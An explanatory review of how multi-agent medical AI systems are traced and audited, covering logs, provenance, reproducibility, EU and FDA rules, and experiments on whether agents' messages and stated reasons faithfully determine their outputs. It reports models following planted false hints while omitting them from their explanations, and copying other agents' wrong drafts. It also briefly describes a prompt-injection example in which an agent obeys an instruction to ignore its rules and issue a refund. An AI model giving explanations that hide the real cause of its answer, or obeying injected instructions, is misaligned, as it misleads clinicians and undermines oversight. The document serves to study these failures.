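# Tracing the outputs of multi-agent medical AI systems, and calibrating clinicians' trust in them

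## The claim that dividing a medical AI system makes it traceable

A modular multi-agent system consists of several agents built on language models, each with its own task, that exchange messages with one another and with ordinary software tools to produce one output. In medicine that output may be a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a proposed treatment. Research groups have built such systems for rare diseases, headache, heart surgery, intensive care and radiology. Many of them argue that dividing the work not only improves the answers but also lets a clinician trace a recommendation to the part of the system that produced it, and so decide how much to trust the system.

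### Language models, agents and tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. If the text is a patient's history followed by a question, the continuation is an answer. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text instead of writing medical rules for it, so when an answer looks odd, there are no written rules to check.

An agent is a language model that has a standing job, such as checking each proposed drug against the patient's other conditions, and can do more than write a reply. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, lists an agent's usual capabilities as planning in steps, memory, tool use, and revising results after feedback.

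In a tool call, the model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool, such as a dose calculator or a database search, and adds the result to the model's next input. When the tool searches for documents and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input, the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

*An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic system that divides the evaluation between a language model and separate modules. The language model first calls a retrieval module, which finds similar earlier treatment plans and uses them to estimate how the new plan ranks. It then calls a checking module, which compares each radiation dose with the limit in the clinical protocol. The model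 writes a short summary only after both modules have run. In testing, the rankings and violations in the summaries always matched the modules' results. A physicist who doubts a figure in a summary knows which module to rerun.

In a single-model system, one language model turns the input into the output, with no separate components in between. A modular system has components, which are parts that one can identify separately, such as an agent, a tool or a retriever. Often one of them is an orchestrator, which decides which other component acts next and what information it gets. The trace is the stored record of what each component received, did and returned during one run.

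The word "agentic", which is common in this literature, blurs the distinction between the two types of system. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, use it for a single model, OpenAI's o3, that searches guidelines and runs calculators while it works on a case. That model has tools but no other agents to work with, so it falls between the two types.

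### Pipelines, orchestrators and panels

The simplest layout is a fixed pipeline, in which the same agents run in the same order every time. *MARC v1* (Shetty, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source example with three agents. An extractor reduces the case to two to four bullet points of evidence and is instructed not to answer the question. A reasoner receives the bullets and the original case, works through the options and ends with a verdict on its own line. An answer agent copies out only the verdict. The software logs each agent's output.

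In a system with an orchestrator, the path through the system depends on the patient. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an orchestrator to direct seven specialist agents, each responsible for one "red flag", a warning sign that a headache may have a dangerous cause. For every case, the orchestrator writes a short routing decision that lists the specialists to call, gives the reason in at most thirty words, and quotes the supporting phrases from the notes. In one example in the paper, it calls only the specialist on irritation of the membranes around the brain, and quotes "stiff neck", "fever" and several laboratory values. Each specialist then answers yes or no, with reasons. Small models sometimes fail to call a specialist that the case needs, so ordinary code checks for missing calls and makes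 them before the system assembles its result.

The members of a panel, by contrast, all answer the same question. In *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes* (2025), a manager agent recruits five specialists to decide whether a patient's notes point to a particular problem. Each votes yes or no and gives reasons. If fewer than four agree, every specialist receives the others' arguments and votes again, for up to three rounds in all. If four still don't agree, the manager summarises the dispute and recruits a new team.

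Other panels combine their agents' opinions differently. The agents in *Social Chain of Thought* (2026) rank the candidate diagnoses, and the system adds up the weighted points each diagnosis gets for its place in the rankings. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) lets a specialist abstain on a diagnosis outside its field and requires a quotation from the clinical note with each vote. In *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists and a supervisor talk instead of voting. When the specialists' probability estimates are within 0.1 of one another, the supervisor reports the average.

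Larger systems go beyond these patterns. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Agents*, object that a scripted sequence adapts poorly to new evidence. Their orchestrator picks each action from a menu (call an agent, look up a guideline, return to an earlier point, stop) after simulating where several candidates would lead. This makes the system more flexible but leaves more to trace, because a language model chooses which component acts and when, whereas a pipeline fixes that order in advance.

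### A patient with asthma and a fast heart rhythm

The following constructed case adapts a sample that Yan and colleagues gave to a single model with tools, but divides the work among five components.

A 24-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after an hour of palpitations. Her pulse is regular at 194 beats per minute, and her blood pressure is 104/70. Massaging the carotid sinus in her neck, which can slow the heart, has not helped. She has asthma, which her inhalers control poorly. Her electrocardiogram fits a supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the heart's main pumping chambers.

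Adenosine is the usual drug. The 2015 guideline of the American cardiology societies (ACC/AHA/HRS) recommends it for the acute treatment of regular rhythms of this kind, but it can also tighten the airways. The sample answer in the original treats asthma as a strict contraindication and settles on verapamil instead. For the constructed case, it is enough that her asthma is a reason not to use adenosine.

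| Component | What it receives | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record reader | Notes, observations, electrocardiogram report | "Woman, 24. Regular fast rhythm, 194. Blood pressure 104/70. Asthma, poorly controlled." |
| Guideline retriever | A search for the acute treatment of that rhythm | A passage recommending adenosine and another on verapamil |
| Drug checker | The drugs in those passages and the reader's summary | A warning that adenosine may narrow this patient's airways |
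| Diagnosing agent | The summary, the passages and the warning | Supraventricular tachycardia; verapamil preferred |
| Synthesiser | All four messages | "Give verapamil, not adenosine, because of her asthma." |

If the record reader omits the patient's asthma from its summary, the retriever still returns the same passages, the drug checker gives no warning, and the synthesiser recommends adenosine. A clinician who opens the trace can see that the summary leaves out the asthma recorded in the notes, and may need only a minute to find the fault.

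That is modular design at its most attractive, but a single model sometimes explains its output too. In the condensed transcript that Yan and colleagues print, the model without tools justifies adenosine in a few lines that never mention asthma, an omission an alert reader could also catch.

### What the designers claim

The usual reason for expecting division to make a system traceable is that agents exchange messages in ordinary language. People can read those messages, as the review *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* points out, whereas the workings of a single model can be extremely hard to understand. Designers rarely state the rest of the argument. It has five premises when assembled from their papers.

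1. **Each component leaves a record.** Wu and colleagues' system stores every routing decision, which in their view gives it "full traceability of routing logic". For Li and colleagues the conversation among their specialists is "a traceable record of role-specific reasoning".

2. **The recorded messages determine the output.** Designers mostly take this for granted. Shetty and colleagues expect their logs to give "a clearer view of how a final answer was produced", and logs can do so only if the answer came about by way of the logged messages. In their own pipeline the reasoner also receives the original case, so it could reach a verdict without using the extractor's bullets at all.

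3. **The output can therefore be assigned to components and sources, and the components themselves can be explained.** Shetty and colleagues promise "stage-wise failure attribution". Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, present DeepRare, in which a central model directs specialised agents and more than forty tools; its reasoning chain, they write, "directly links each inference step to trusted medical evidence". But finding the responsible agent leads to another language model, which may be as opaque as the undivided system was. Yan and colleagues concede as much about their tool-using model: the process that decides why, when and how to call a tool "remains a black box".

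4. **Agreement between components is added confirmation, and division costs neither accuracy nor clarity.** Panels that stop once enough members agree rely on the first half of this. As for the second, King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, introduce Microsoft's orchestrator for a virtual panel of physicians and write that orchestration improves on individual models while "enhancing safety, transparency, and adaptability". Chen, Albarqawi and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision-Making*, credit their intensive-care agents with better "process transparency and prediction accuracy", although on their own transparency score the single-agent version came out slightly ahead, 86.21 to 85.5.

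5. **Clinicians who see all this trust the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.** What designers actually promise tends to be vaguer. Zhao and colleagues call for "transparent, traceable reasoning to support clinician trust and accountability", and King and Nori hope that consistency and transparency will "ultimately build trust from users". More trust helps patients only if it goes to the right answers, so the useful form of the claim concerns calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is.

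Good logging software is nearly enough to make the first premise true. The other four premises are empirical, and papers that introduce a new system tend to assert them more than test them. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that they describe a framework without a full benchmark, and they list error localisation among the things that future work should measure.

Dividing a system can also introduce new errors. Wu and colleagues warn of cascading errors, which can start when the orchestrator sends a case to the wrong specialist. An undivided model cannot fail in quite that way, so some of the errors a trace would help find exist only because the system is divided.

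Even when a system stores a record, clinicians may not be able to use it. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Within the MDT Room* that earlier debating systems for rare diseases give clinicians long, linear discussion logs, which make it hard to inspect the reasoning or intervene before the debate ends.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of what a clinician reads in a trace is explanation written by a language model. An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output. It can have either property without the other.

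In the asthma case, the synthesiser's recommendation was "Give verapamil, not adenosine, because of her asthma." If someone deletes the asthma from the notes, runs the system again, and the recommendation changes to adenosine, then the asthma made the difference and the explanation is faithful.

Now suppose that another system prints the same sentence but recommends verapamil whether or not the notes mention asthma. Perhaps its language model was trained on many exam questions in which a young woman with this rhythm is given verapamil. The explanation is as plausible as before, since asthma is a good reason to avoid adenosine, but the asthma did not cause the recommendation. A faithful explanation would have to mention the exam questions, which no cardiologist would accept as a reason for giving a drug.

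Close reading of the two sentences would not show which system produced which. The rest of the trace might not help either, because in both systems the reader's summary lists asthma and the drug checker issues its warning. The systems differ in whether the synthesiser's output depended on that summary and warning.

Designers most often offer expert review as evidence for the quality of their explanations. Ten rare-disease physicians examined DeepRare's reasoning chains for 180 cases, and Zhao and colleagues report 95.4% agreement, which they take to confirm that the intermediate steps are medically valid and traceable to authoritative sources. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which presents a different rare-disease system, describes the figure more narrowly as a score for reference accuracy. Checking references is useful because language models can invent them, but a system that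 settled on a disease first and then searched for supporting papers could score just as well. The physicians' verdict is strong evidence that the chains are plausible and well sourced, but it provides very little evidence about whether they are faithful.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about language-model agents in general: a reader can follow an agent's actions in the log, but the reasons it gives may omit the findings behind a decision. Their system, Decision2Care, writes no explanations. It records a probability for every option at each step and finishes a case in a couple of seconds, so a reviewer can remove a test result and rerun the case.

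Removing two blood tests for pancreatic enzymes, lipase and amylase, lowered accuracy on patients with pancreatitis by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports instead did not change it. On this evidence, an explanation that credited those diagnoses to the scan would usually have been wrong about the cause, though most doctors would have found it reasonable.

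## What a record of the run shows

A good record lets someone work out what each component received and returned. Repeating the run is harder, and explaining why it went as it did is harder still.

### What a trace has to contain

Suppose the system in the asthma case recommended adenosine, and a week later a hospital investigator opens the trace to find out how. To reconstruct the run, the investigator needs:

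- The patient's data as they stood at that moment. If a nurse added the asthma to the notes an hour after the run, the notes now contain it, and the investigator will wrongly blame the record reader for leaving it out.
- The exact version and settings of each language model. A product name isn't enough, because providers update the model behind the name.
- The full prompt for every call. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, which presents software for finding the step that caused an agent's failure, counts the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the whole message history as part of the state from which an agent decides.
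- The retrieved passages, with the edition they came from. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, a design without a prototype, would store the exact section and version of a guideline and a grade for the strength of its evidence.
- The inputs and outputs of every tool. Silence from the drug checker means one thing if it received the asthma and another if it didn't.
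- The orchestrator's choices, kept apart from anyone else's. In Wu and colleagues' headache system, ordinary code adds specialist calls that the orchestrator forgot. A trace that doesn't mark those calls makes the orchestrator look more reliable than it was.
- Whatever the software cut or summarised between components. Language models accept a limited amount of text, so software often shortens long histories. If the trace holds the long version, the investigator will assume that the next agent saw things it never received.

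Working systems can store much less. *CardioAgent* (2026) describes a cardiology prototype, whose stated aims include traceability, in which one language model chooses among thirteen clinical tools and a search of European guidelines. Its log has one entry per question, with the time, a session number, the question, the names of the tools in order, the number of tools, the final response and the running time. The entry does not include tool inputs, retrieved passages or the model version. A separate analyser reconstructs the inputs and results of the tool calls, but an investigator with only the log entry would not have them.

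The prototype also scores its own documentation from 0 to 100. A run earns 25 points for retrieving the patient's record, 25 for consulting the guidelines, 20 for using a safety tool, 15 for using at least two tools and 15 for including a statement of responsibility. The designers rightly don't present the score as a measure of correct advice, since a run could earn all 100 points after retrieving the wrong page of the guidelines.

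### Provenance records

A trace usually lists events chronologically, while a provenance record arranges the same material by origin. For each item, the record names the component that produced it and the items that component had available. A short provenance record for the asthma case, in a run where everything goes well, might look like this.

| Item | Produced by | Had to work from |
| --- | --- | --- |
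| A. Patient summary | Record reader, 14:02:10 | Notes as saved at 14:01, observations, electrocardiogram report |
| B. Passages on adenosine and verapamil | Guideline retriever, 14:02:12 | Search phrase; 2015 guideline, section on acute treatment |
| C. Warning about her airways | Drug checker, 14:02:13 | A; the drug names in B |
| D. Diagnosis, with verapamil preferred | Diagnosing agent, 14:02:19 | A, B, C |
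| E. "Give verapamil, not adenosine, because of her asthma." | Synthesiser, 14:02:24 | A, B, C, D |

A clinician who doubts the word "asthma" in E can follow it back to A and from there to the notes. If the hospital learns that its retriever has been using a superseded guideline, it can also trace forward to every recommendation that had a passage from that guideline among its inputs, and call back the patients.

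The third column shows that the synthesiser had four items in its prompt, but the record would look the same if it had ignored three of them.

Alu and Oluwadare also want the log to be tamper-evident, so that any later change to an entry can be detected. They discuss blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose past entries nobody can alter, but worry that public ones are too slow for clinical use. Tamper-evidence matters after an injury, when a vendor or hospital may have reasons to change the log, but it can't recover information the software never stored.

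### Running the same case again

Even with a complete trace, an investigator who gives a hosted model the same inputs may well not get the same run again.

A language model scores every possible next piece of text, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring piece. CardioAgent used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee identical output from run to run.

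Shah attributes the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding. Adding the two fours first gives 1,010. A provider's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the servers carry out the sums. When two candidate words are almost tied, the small difference that results can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that word. Some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting.

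Dividing the work among more model calls creates more opportunities for such differences. Suppose each call to a language model has a 95% chance of repeating its output word for word, independently of the others. A run with three calls then repeats exactly about 86% of the time (0.95³), and a run with twenty calls about 36% (0.95²⁰). Most of the variation may be harmless, since two differently worded summaries can lead to the same drug, but a single rerun isn't enough to tell. Shah's software therefore reports how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones, without guaranteeing reproduction.

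Shah did get exact replays from a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draws). A hospital with its own hardware could do the same, but it would have to give up models that companies offer only as a hosted service.

The system's components also change over time, as providers retire old models, hospitals update their guideline collections, and developers revise their tools. An investigator can still read the stored outputs, because that doesn't require running a model. But the investigator has to rerun the system to find out what it would have recommended if the summary had mentioned asthma, and two years after an injury, the version that wrote the recommendation may no longer exist.

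### What even a complete trace leaves out

One of CardioAgent's nine synthetic test cases combined warfarin, which thins the blood, with the painkiller ibuprofen. The designers expected the agent to call its drug-interaction tool. It called a more general tool for validating recommendations instead, but still identified the danger and proposed paracetamol. The trace shows this substitution, but not why the agent chose that tool or whether the warning came from the tool's result or from what the model had learned in training.

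In another case, the agent searched the guidelines up to six times and took 82.3 seconds, compared with 6.5 to 13.4 seconds in the other eight cases, without a matching improvement in the answer. The designers found the repetition in the trace and now propose a limit on consecutive searches. Tracing worked well here, and they could devise a fix without knowing why the model kept searching.

An orchestrator can also output reasons for its choices, as the one in Wu and colleagues' system does for its routing decisions. Those reasons are worth storing, but they are further output from the same model and may be plausible without reflecting how it made the choices.

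Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but hospitals can't log the full text when providers withhold it or return only a summary, as they often do. CardioAgent records only what can be observed from outside the model, such as tool calls and retrieved evidence, with no claim of access to the model's private reasoning. It also doesn't present written reasoning as a faithful explanation of how the model reached its answer.

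Some experimental systems remove the readable messages as well. A language model works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and turns them into words only at the end. In these systems, agents pass the vectors directly to one another, which saves the work of writing and rereading text. Software can store every number exactly, so the trace is technically complete, but a cardiologist can't read it. The medical panels and pipelines described earlier exchange text, and they can claim to be traceable only if they continue to do so.

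### Order in time and cause

In the asthma case, the drug checker issues its warning at 14:02:13 and the synthesiser recommends verapamil eleven seconds later, but that order doesn't show that the warning caused the recommendation.

People can also misdiagnose a failure by blaming the step closest to the harm. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The log entry closest to the loss is the call to the refund tool, but that call only carried out the decision made in the previous step, so repairing the tool would not fix the problem.

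A provenance record can help in a limited way, by ruling out causes. If components run in parallel, the drug checker may finish before the synthesiser without its warning reaching the synthesiser's prompt. The record would show that the prompt did not contain the warning, so the warning could not have influenced the recommendation unless it travelled by some unrecorded route.

Alu and Oluwadare want every step logged so that clinicians can later review "why and how a decision was made". A log can help show how, by recording which steps occurred and what they contained, and fuller traces make failures easier to locate. But finding out why requires rerunning the system with something changed, as in the rerun with the asthma deleted from the notes.

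### What European law requires

Articles 12 to 14 of the European Union's AI Act cover logging, transparency and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the manufacturer after sale and by the organisation that uses the system. Only for remote biometric identification does the article list minimum contents, such as the start and end time of each use. For medical systems, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It doesn't mention prompts, retrieved passages or messages between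 agents.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, matches the article to familiar practices: logging a model's inputs and outputs to find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, watching for gradual drift, and giving datasets and training runs unique identifiers. These practices are closer to quality control over thousands of cases than to reconstructing how a system reached its recommendation for one patient.

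Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, here usually a hospital. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence), disregard its output and stop it.

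None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

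These duties may be reduced before they take effect. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. This reform is not yet law, but on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed the removal of duplicated requirements, as Calea Europeană reported in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's members also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

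### The American test of a reviewable basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts instead with whether a piece of software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its final guidance on an exemption that Congress created in 2016. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a full transcript of it.

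Software is exempt if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Under Criterion 4, it must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

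To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show any missing or unexpected patient data. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

On its own, the drug checker in the asthma case resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that can be exempt, which warns that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain kind of beta-blocker. But the whole system would probably be a device, however good its trace. A patient with a pulse of 194 needs treatment soon, and the FDA says that software for time-critical decisions fails Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have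 to act urgently.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach, and still hasn't settled when a decision counts as time-critical. The examples give some idea; software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, for instance, remains a device.

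Keeping a log and giving doctors a basis they can review are separate tasks, and a system can do either without the other. The FDA wants developers to avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. A trace with every prompt from five components does the opposite, although an investigator would want all of it. A single model could print the guideline passage, the entry in the notes that records the asthma, and a remark that the file contains no recent lung-function test. A doctor with ten minutes could check the recommendation against those, even if the software had kept no log.

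The FDA also thinks it helps clinicians to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. Developers of older, rule-based software can easily show this by printing the rule that fired, because that rule produced the recommendation. A language model can also print a match between patient and guideline, but that match may not be what produced its recommendation.

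## Whether the visible intermediate steps determine the answer

The second premise behind the claim of traceability is that the messages in the trace determine the output. This requires each message to be a causal mediator, an intermediate result through which the input affects the output, so that changing the message changes the output accordingly. For example, a laboratory result mediates between a blood sample and a dose if the doctor would have prescribed a different dose after seeing a different result. If the doctor had already decided on the dose, the result did not affect it, even though it is in the file.

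### Two paths to the same recommendation

The last agent in a system can often get the patient's data both from the specialists' messages, which carry some of it, and directly from the record, as the reasoner in Shetty and colleagues' pipeline does.

Suppose the synthesiser in the asthma case also reads the notes and writes, "Give verapamil. The drug checker found that adenosine may narrow her airways." The second sentence reports the warning accurately. But the notes mention poorly controlled asthma, and the synthesiser's language model probably learned in training that asthma is a reason for caution with adenosine. So it might have recommended verapamil even if the drug checker had never run.

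An investigator can test whether the visible intermediate steps determine the answer by editing the intermediate outputs the synthesiser receives and leaving the rest of its prompt unchanged. The table shows what the synthesiser would recommend under three assumptions about what affects its answer. "Notes" here includes the record reader's summary.

| What the synthesiser receives | If only the warning matters | If only the notes matter | If either is enough |
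| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma in the notes, and the warning | Verapamil | Verapamil | Verapamil |
| Asthma in the notes, no warning | Adenosine | Verapamil | Verapamil |
| No asthma in the notes, but the warning | Verapamil | Adenosine | Verapamil |
| Neither | Adenosine | Adenosine | Adenosine |

If the investigator deletes only the warning and the system still recommends verapamil, the warning may have been irrelevant, or it may have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient. Tests that delete one thing at a time therefore miss some real causes. The investigator can learn more by replacing the warning with "No reason to avoid adenosine", keeping the asthma in the notes, and checking which of the two the recommendation follows.

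The direct path from the notes to the synthesiser is useful because, if the drug checker fails, the synthesiser may still pick up the asthma. Few patients would want to lose that protection to make the trace easier to follow. But a message explains less about the final answer when the synthesiser could have reached that answer without it.

### Editing a checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on language models that fill in a checklist, or something similar, before they decide. Developers like this arrangement because a doctor could correct an item on a diagnostic checklist and expect the decision to reflect the correction. To check whether it does, the researchers chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the checklist into the decision, so there is exactly one correct decision after each edit.

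In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer. It marks six to eight rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. For one answer about silicon, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, placed the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, and had the model generate the grade again. It gave a 6, the correct grade for the edited checklist.

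That was a counterfactual edit, which introduces an error into a correct checklist to change the implied decision. A correction replaces a wrong checklist with the right one. In another case, the model had marked too many items true and given a grade of 6. With the corrected checklist, which had two true items, it gave a grade of 2.

The other three tasks have the same structure. In one, the model fact-checks a claim by answering yes-or-no questions about it. In another, it checks a statement against a table by writing a formal query. In the last, it lists the value of each variable in a short Python program line by line, then predicts what the program will return.

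Call the model's checklist m, its decision y, and the fixed rule C, so that C(m) is the decision the checklist implies. After the edit, the checklist is m′ and the new decision is y′. The researchers calculated two measures over N cases:

- Consistency before the edit = (number of cases in which y = C(m)) ÷ N
- Consistency before and after = (number of cases in which y = C(m) and also y′ = C(m′)) ÷ N

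A model could ignore its checklist and still score 100% on the first measure if it reached the same decisions another way. The gap between the two measures is the share of cases in which the decision matched the checklist before the checklist was changed but not after.

Across twelve models, the average gap was around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. In fact-checking, the verdict matched the model's own checklist in about 72% of cases, but it matched both before and after the edit in only about 49%. Roughly a third of the verdicts that looked faithful therefore didn't match the edited checklist. The gap was smaller on the table task, mainly because the models' answers seldom matched their own queries even before the edit.

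Larger models did better only on some tasks. In grading, where it's hard to get the score without adding up the items, the gap for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 6 points. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) In the programming task, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, was consistent with its own list of variables 74% of the time before the edit, but only 16% of the time both before and after it. Somov and colleagues think that a model good at code works out the result from the program instead of using the edited list. A strong medical model can often diagnose a patient from the notes alone, so a synthesiser with access to the notes seems closer to the programming case than to the grading case.

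Models also followed counterfactual edits, which would turn a right answer wrong, more often than they followed corrections. This may be partly because corrections were only possible in cases where the model had made a mistake, and those cases were probably harder. Still, a clinician who edits a checklist will usually be trying to correct it.

#### Handing the last step to a tool

The researchers then had eight of the models pass their checklists to a small program that applied the rule and returned the decision, instead of writing a grade themselves. The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions included two small models in the grading task, which still had gaps of 26 and 18 points because they made errors copying the checklist into the tool call.

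This nearly fixes traceability, since the decision now follows from whatever the model passes to the tool. But it didn't improve the decisions. Average accuracy barely changed in grading (28% without the tool, 29% with it) and fell in the other three tasks, for instance from 59% to 50% in fact-checking. Models that judged the claims without any checklist were right 82% of the time. If the checklist is wrong, a program that applies the rule perfectly will still return the wrong decision.

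Telling the model that someone might have edited the checklist, and that the checklist took priority, had small and erratic effects. Training two models to prefer replies that followed an edit over replies that ignored it worked better. One 8-billion-parameter model went from 52% to 73% on the stricter measure in grading. In fact-checking, the same model's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of its verdicts that matched the unedited checklist rose from 72% to 93%. But the share of cases in which its verdicts matched the checklist both before and after the edit stayed at about 30%. Anyone who judged the model only by its accuracy and by how well its verdicts matched its unedited checklists would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to use them.

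None of these tasks is medical, and most diagnoses don't follow from a checklist by a fixed rule. All the models were open, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it, so current models that reason at length may behave differently. A single model wrote both the checklist and the decision, whereas in a modular system the intermediate result comes from another agent.

### Messages from another agent

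Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested how one agent's draft answer to a question affects a second agent's answer. The second agent received the draft together with its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or the layout of a database. The researchers kept that evidence fixed and hid the draft, showed it, or reversed its conclusion. They used five sets of questions, none of them medical, and five models as the second agent.

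When the second agent had its own evidence, the draft hardly changed its average accuracy, because the draft helped in some cases and did harm in others, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Of 2,667 questions that the second agent could answer correctly by itself, it got 297 (11%) wrong after seeing the draft. In the worst combination of model and questions, the figure was 32%. In 77 of the 82 such failures that the researchers examined, the second agent had given the same wrong answer as the draft.

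Reversing the draft's conclusion also changed the answers. In all eleven combinations tested, turning a correct conclusion into a wrong one lowered accuracy, and the opposite change raised it. So messages between agents can mediate the answer. Whether the prompt called the draft a teammate's work or unverified tool output made no detectable difference. Letting the second agent answer before it saw the draft didn't protect it against wrong drafts either.

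Somov and colleagues' models often ignored an edited checklist, whereas these models often followed a message even when good evidence contradicted it. The form of the intermediate result may explain some of the difference. A model has to work out a decision from a checklist, but a draft states an answer that the next agent can copy. Gong and colleagues found that, in some of the combinations, changing only the stated conclusion was enough to shift the answers, even with all the contradictory reasoning left in place.

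In a medical system, a synthesiser may recommend verapamil in one case for reasons unconnected with the drug checker, and in another adopt a specialist's mistake even though the notes it received show the right answer. The two traces could look equally orderly.

### Reasons written by medical models

Specialist agents' messages usually contain reasons as well as verdicts. Several recent studies test whether the reasons medical models write reflect what the models used to reach their answers.

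The clearest result comes from *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 medical exam questions with a false hint added, such as "The correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted wrong option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When a model follows a hint but explains its answer in purely clinical terms, the explanation leaves out the actual cause. A message from another agent could act as the same kind of hint.

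The same study blanked out one step of the models' reasoning at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, calls this the closest thing so far to a clinical test of faithful reasoning, but notes that it is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

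In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then removed those concepts from the question one by one. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which they interpret as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

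That reading may be too harsh. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray would keep the diagnosis if the cough were deleted from the notes, even though the cough was part of the reason for it. Correct answers tend to have more than one finding in their favour, so they would probably survive single deletions more often than wrong answers even if the model's explanations were faithful. The 10% figure has the same weakness. Both numbers show that most of the stated reasons weren't individually necessary, but the models may still have used them.

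Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* by examining the reasoning as well as the answer. They changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions, such as a patient's age, a negation or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the model still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. In 72.9% of cases across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

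Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning that describes a patient other than the one in the question is harder to excuse than an unchanged answer. The share was 26% for one model and 96% for another, and most of the models in this part of the study were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

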